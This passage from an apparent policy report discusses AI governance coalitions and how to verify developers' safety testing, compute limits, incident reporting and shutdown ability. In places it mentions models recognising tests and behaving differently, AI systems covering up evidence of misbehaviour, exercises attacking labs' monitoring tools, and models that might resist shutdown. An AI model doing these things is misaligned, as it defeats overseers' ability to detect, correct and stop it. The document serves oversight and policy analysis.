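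This view is right about limits on how capable models may become. A limit that neither the United States nor China accepts restricts almost nobody who could exceed it. Even in the invented example, the two outsiders account for most of the risk that remains after three developers adopt safeguards. The view is less convincing for incident reporting, government purchasing and conditions on market access, which other countries can introduce without either country's permission.

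It also leaves open what would bring the United States and China in. The United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry, according to Chatham House. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, expect a lasting system to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse for governments than coordinating. That fits what happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when Gordon Brown used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation. Burnham hopes to follow this model, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), but he would be doing so without a crash to push governments to act. The incidents of 2026 produced two calls and a warning channel, so binding limits would presumably require something worse.

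Waiting for a crisis is a bad plan if the first serious one could be irreversible. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves recommend preparing in advance, and Schwab and colleagues describe their argument as requiring existing institutions that governments can build on. A coalition that has already agreed on tests and a reporting format would give governments something to adopt in the weeks after a disaster. The argument that both powers are necessary therefore gives others less reason to wait than it first appears to.

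In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the two powers don't need to trust each other first. He proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would give each side enough confidence that the other is also constrained. This makes it easier to imagine both countries joining, but the pact still depends on them doing so.

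### Can middle powers begin alone?

No middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but together they can preserve some real choice over technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help these countries cooperate. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close gaps in their own laws before countries agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

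Their survey is also good evidence of how little these governments have done so far. It examined 20 jurisdictions for four kinds of rule: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. The prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so regulators usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they can act. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to carry out evaluations.

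Leicht thinks this kind of weakness shows that middle powers have chosen the wrong target. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that sees control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Gideon Rachman is also sceptical. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

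Dependence is a strong argument against threatening to ban American models or withhold chip equipment, but a much weaker one against testing, incident reports or purchasing rules, which do not require a country to give up access. Leicht's alternative also has a gap, because rules on how people use AI cannot prevent an incident like the one in July, which happened before anyone had deployed the agents. The best case for starting alone is therefore that middle powers can make some developers somewhat safer and have standards ready for the others.

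### Would only careful developers pay?

A coalition might also burden only the developers that were already trying to be careful, who would then lose customers and researchers to the others. The third row of the table shows this outcome, which is a serious objection to coalitions that rely on pledges. The companies that made their pause pledges conditional on what their competitors do clearly take this danger seriously.

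The objection is weaker when a rule binds everyone who sells in a market, as the AI Act binds Meta. A purchasing rule shared by several governments would put the most pressure on companies that do not yet publish a framework or admit testers, since the careful ones would already qualify. Small developers could still struggle with the fixed costs, although regulators can help by exempting companies whose models are well below the frontier.

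Whether the outsiders speed up also depends on how much the safeguards slow down the developers that adopt them. Delaying a model by six months gives rivals a lot of time to gain ground, while protecting its weights or reporting an incident gives them very little. A coalition that can reach only some developers should therefore start with safeguards that barely slow them down, and ask for long delays only when it can apply them to the rivals as well.

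## Checking compliance and keeping pace with the technology

Testing models and reporting incidents barely slow a developer down, but a coalition that asks for both still has to find out who is doing them, and quickly, because slow detection can end a deal that both sides would otherwise have kept. Governments and companies keep returning to four promises about frontier AI: to test models, to keep training runs below some limit, to report incidents, and to be able to shut a model down. Checking each promise would require different evidence.

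### Did the developer run the tests?

To confirm that a company tested a model, a checker needs to see the raw results, know exactly which version the company tested, and verify that the company later deployed that version, none of which a published score shows. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments rely on public information, and when one does use confidential material, the developer can heavily influence its timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes standard "assurance levels" that specify what a reader must take on trust to believe an audit. A coalition could write a minimum level into its text, which would be much easier to check than the Paris Call's promise of outside evaluation "where appropriate".

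A genuine test can still miss the danger. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. An evaluator who tests only the model may miss what it can do with the software around it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

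An outsider with access can catch mistakes that the public would never see. METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on an internal survey. METR objected to the sample size, among other things, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

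Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about verifying safety is premature. Companies rarely make claims about risk that are standardized enough to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. This is a strong objection to certifying models as safe. It is a weaker objection to a narrower promise to run specific tests, because an evaluator can confirm that a company ran an agreed test on an agreed model without knowing how much the result proves.

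### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to non-public models and records. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions.

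Anthropic started with METR in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's conditions.

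| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
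| Control over findings | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. All three evaluators in the table may tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. This right is valuable, but it does not replace the evidence. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. A government reading the assessment learns what METR thinks and roughly what is missing,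 but cannot judge for itself whether the conclusion follows.

OpenAI gives its assessors less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise, a judgment that seems fair.

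Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. Early in 2026 METR ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies shaped the process, which included an option to leave silently and a high bar for contesting redactions. A silent exit is a serious weakness in any system of checks because the incentive to use it is strongest for the company with the most to hide.

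Governments could help by requiring that complete reports go to a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Transluce's unredacted findings will instead go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is not a public body. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. But each additional organisation that holds a company's secrets gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

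### Did a training run stay under a limit?

A limit on training usually means a limit on *compute*, the total number of calculations in a training run. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is only a proxy for danger, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a rule about safety itself.

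Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer described its declared training runs accurately and that it had no undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features built into AI chips, which could log what each chip does
- taps on the network that carries data between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
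- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them thoroughly against attack, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances considerably. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so they would probably work better at a company in California than in a secret military project.

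Power use is a promising signal of AI training because training makes many chips work in step, so their combined power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. This rhythm is absent when the chips are answering users' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter designed to detect the rhythm, and finds that hiding the rhythm is costly but sometimes works. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much undeclared computation could take place without contradicting a power record.

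A small gap in a site's records can be enough to hide a breach of a computing limit. Suppose a site has 200,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, and inspectors can account for its work only to within 5 percent. The unexplained 5 percent is equivalent to the work of 10,000 chips, which could reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. If the limit were fifty times higher, those chips would need about four years to reach it.

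Hidden sites raise the same difficulty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the sites of only 15 percent. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large facilities, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

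Only a handful of companies can make new chips, so these are easier to track than existing hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for existing hidden chips to be the first check to fail as dangerous models need less compute. A coalition can verify a high compute limit fairly well, but such a limit permits more dangerous models. Small hidden sites could break the low limits that would prevent those models.

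### Did the developer report the incident, and can it stop the model?

When a developer reports no incidents, outsiders cannot tell whether it had none, missed some or hid some. The victim of an attack on someone else's system can report it, but staff are often the only witnesses to a near miss inside a company. This makes the whistleblower channels in the Paris Call more useful than they may look.

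Shared reports would let governments estimate how many incidents they are missing. Suppose victims report 20 incidents in a year, developers report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers therefore reported 60 percent of the incidents on the victims' list. If they also reported 60 percent of all other incidents, their 30 reports imply about 50 incidents in total. They probably report a smaller share of incidents that nobody else knows about, so the true number would be higher.

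Developers can also fail to notice an incident. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. Two exercises found new vulnerabilities in such tools. In the first, which METR published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, and published it in October.

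These weaknesses affect shutdown too, because nobody presses the switch until an alarm goes off. An outside observer could test the switch itself in an unannounced drill by choosing a running system, asking staff to stop it and timing how long every copy takes to stop. A coalition could promise, for example, to be able to stop any training run within ten minutes and to demonstrate this twice a year. But a drill with a cooperative model reveals little about whether staff could stop one that is trying to avoid shutdown. Cutting power to a whole data centre is more reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort, but it doesn't stop copies running elsewhere.

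### How far AI moves while a treaty enters into force

Even a commitment that others can check may be out of date by the time it applies. METR tracks AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The landmine treaty, which was very quick for a treaty, was signed 14 months after its first conference and entered into force 15 months later. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about 15-fold by signature and about 270-fold by entry into force.

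This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and the answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| If task length doubles every | Growth in 14 months | Growth in 29 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 15-fold | 270-fold |
| 7.2 months | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 5-fold |

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though the task lengths were much less certain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. At an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's data on its own work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A constant gap would not change the rate of growth,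 but Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the trend from June to October. The slower rows of the table may therefore be closer to real work, but even at those rates AI would advance well beyond what a rule was written for.

Fast growth could also make a threshold impossible to measure. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now manage tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. A 270-fold increase would mean tasks that take more than three years of full-time work, and researchers could hardly time people on enough of those to build a test. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours is more durable than a list of tests, which can become outdated in months, because the duty makes sense whatever models can do.

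### Rules that can change without a new treaty

One design is a threshold that triggers a meeting, as the September Call suggested. Governments do not have to agree in advance on how they will respond, which is usually the hardest part to negotiate, but they must agree on who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A company and an evaluator can disagree about that even when they agree on the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A coalition could avoid deadlock by letting any two members call the meeting, since an unnecessary meeting does little harm.

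Governments can also put technical details in an annex that they can change without ratification. At their meetings, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the cuts for chemicals already on its list by consensus or, if that fails, by a special majority. The change binds every party about six months after formal notice. In 1987 governments agreed to halve the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would phase them out by 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that countries must ratify.

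An informal coalition can change its control list as soon as its members agree, without ratification, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for turboexpanders in 2025. The delay comes afterwards, when each member has to amend its own law. The EU shortens this step with *delegated acts*, which the European Commission writes and which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Commission uses them to update the EU's export control list and can also use them to change the AI Act's compute threshold.

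Scheduled reviews force governments to reconsider a rule even when none of them wants to propose doing so. At the rate METR reports, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year, so the five-year cycle of the Paris climate agreement would be far too slow. Officials can meet every six months to review test procedures, even though ministers will not.

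Somebody also has to prepare the reviews, or a list becomes outdated, as the nuclear suppliers' list did during the group's 13-year break. A coalition with no secretariat could borrow specialists from national testing institutes, who could propose a new test within weeks of seeing a new capability. But the host government might influence them, and AI companies can offer them much higher pay.

### Easy to change, easy to weaken

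If members can tighten a rule quickly, they can also loosen it quickly, much as Anthropic did with its pause pledge and the United States did with the missile regime's limits on drones. A slow procedure protects a promise from a new government that dislikes it. The pressure to loosen a rule will probably be greatest just as the rule starts to matter, when a developer is about to cross a threshold and a rival is close behind.

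Members could let a majority tighten a rule but require consensus and a six-month wait to loosen it. That would deter some governments, which might have to follow rules they had voted against. It would also make mistakes hard to fix. Mistakes are likely while testing methods are so immature, and members should be able to drop a useless test quickly.

Members would do better to make the tests easy to change but the duties hard to change, including the duties to test, report incidents and admit evaluators. The thresholds that determine which models are covered are a difficult case because raising one looks like a technical adjustment but can exempt the model that prompted the review. Members should therefore make raising a threshold as hard as repealing the duty itself.
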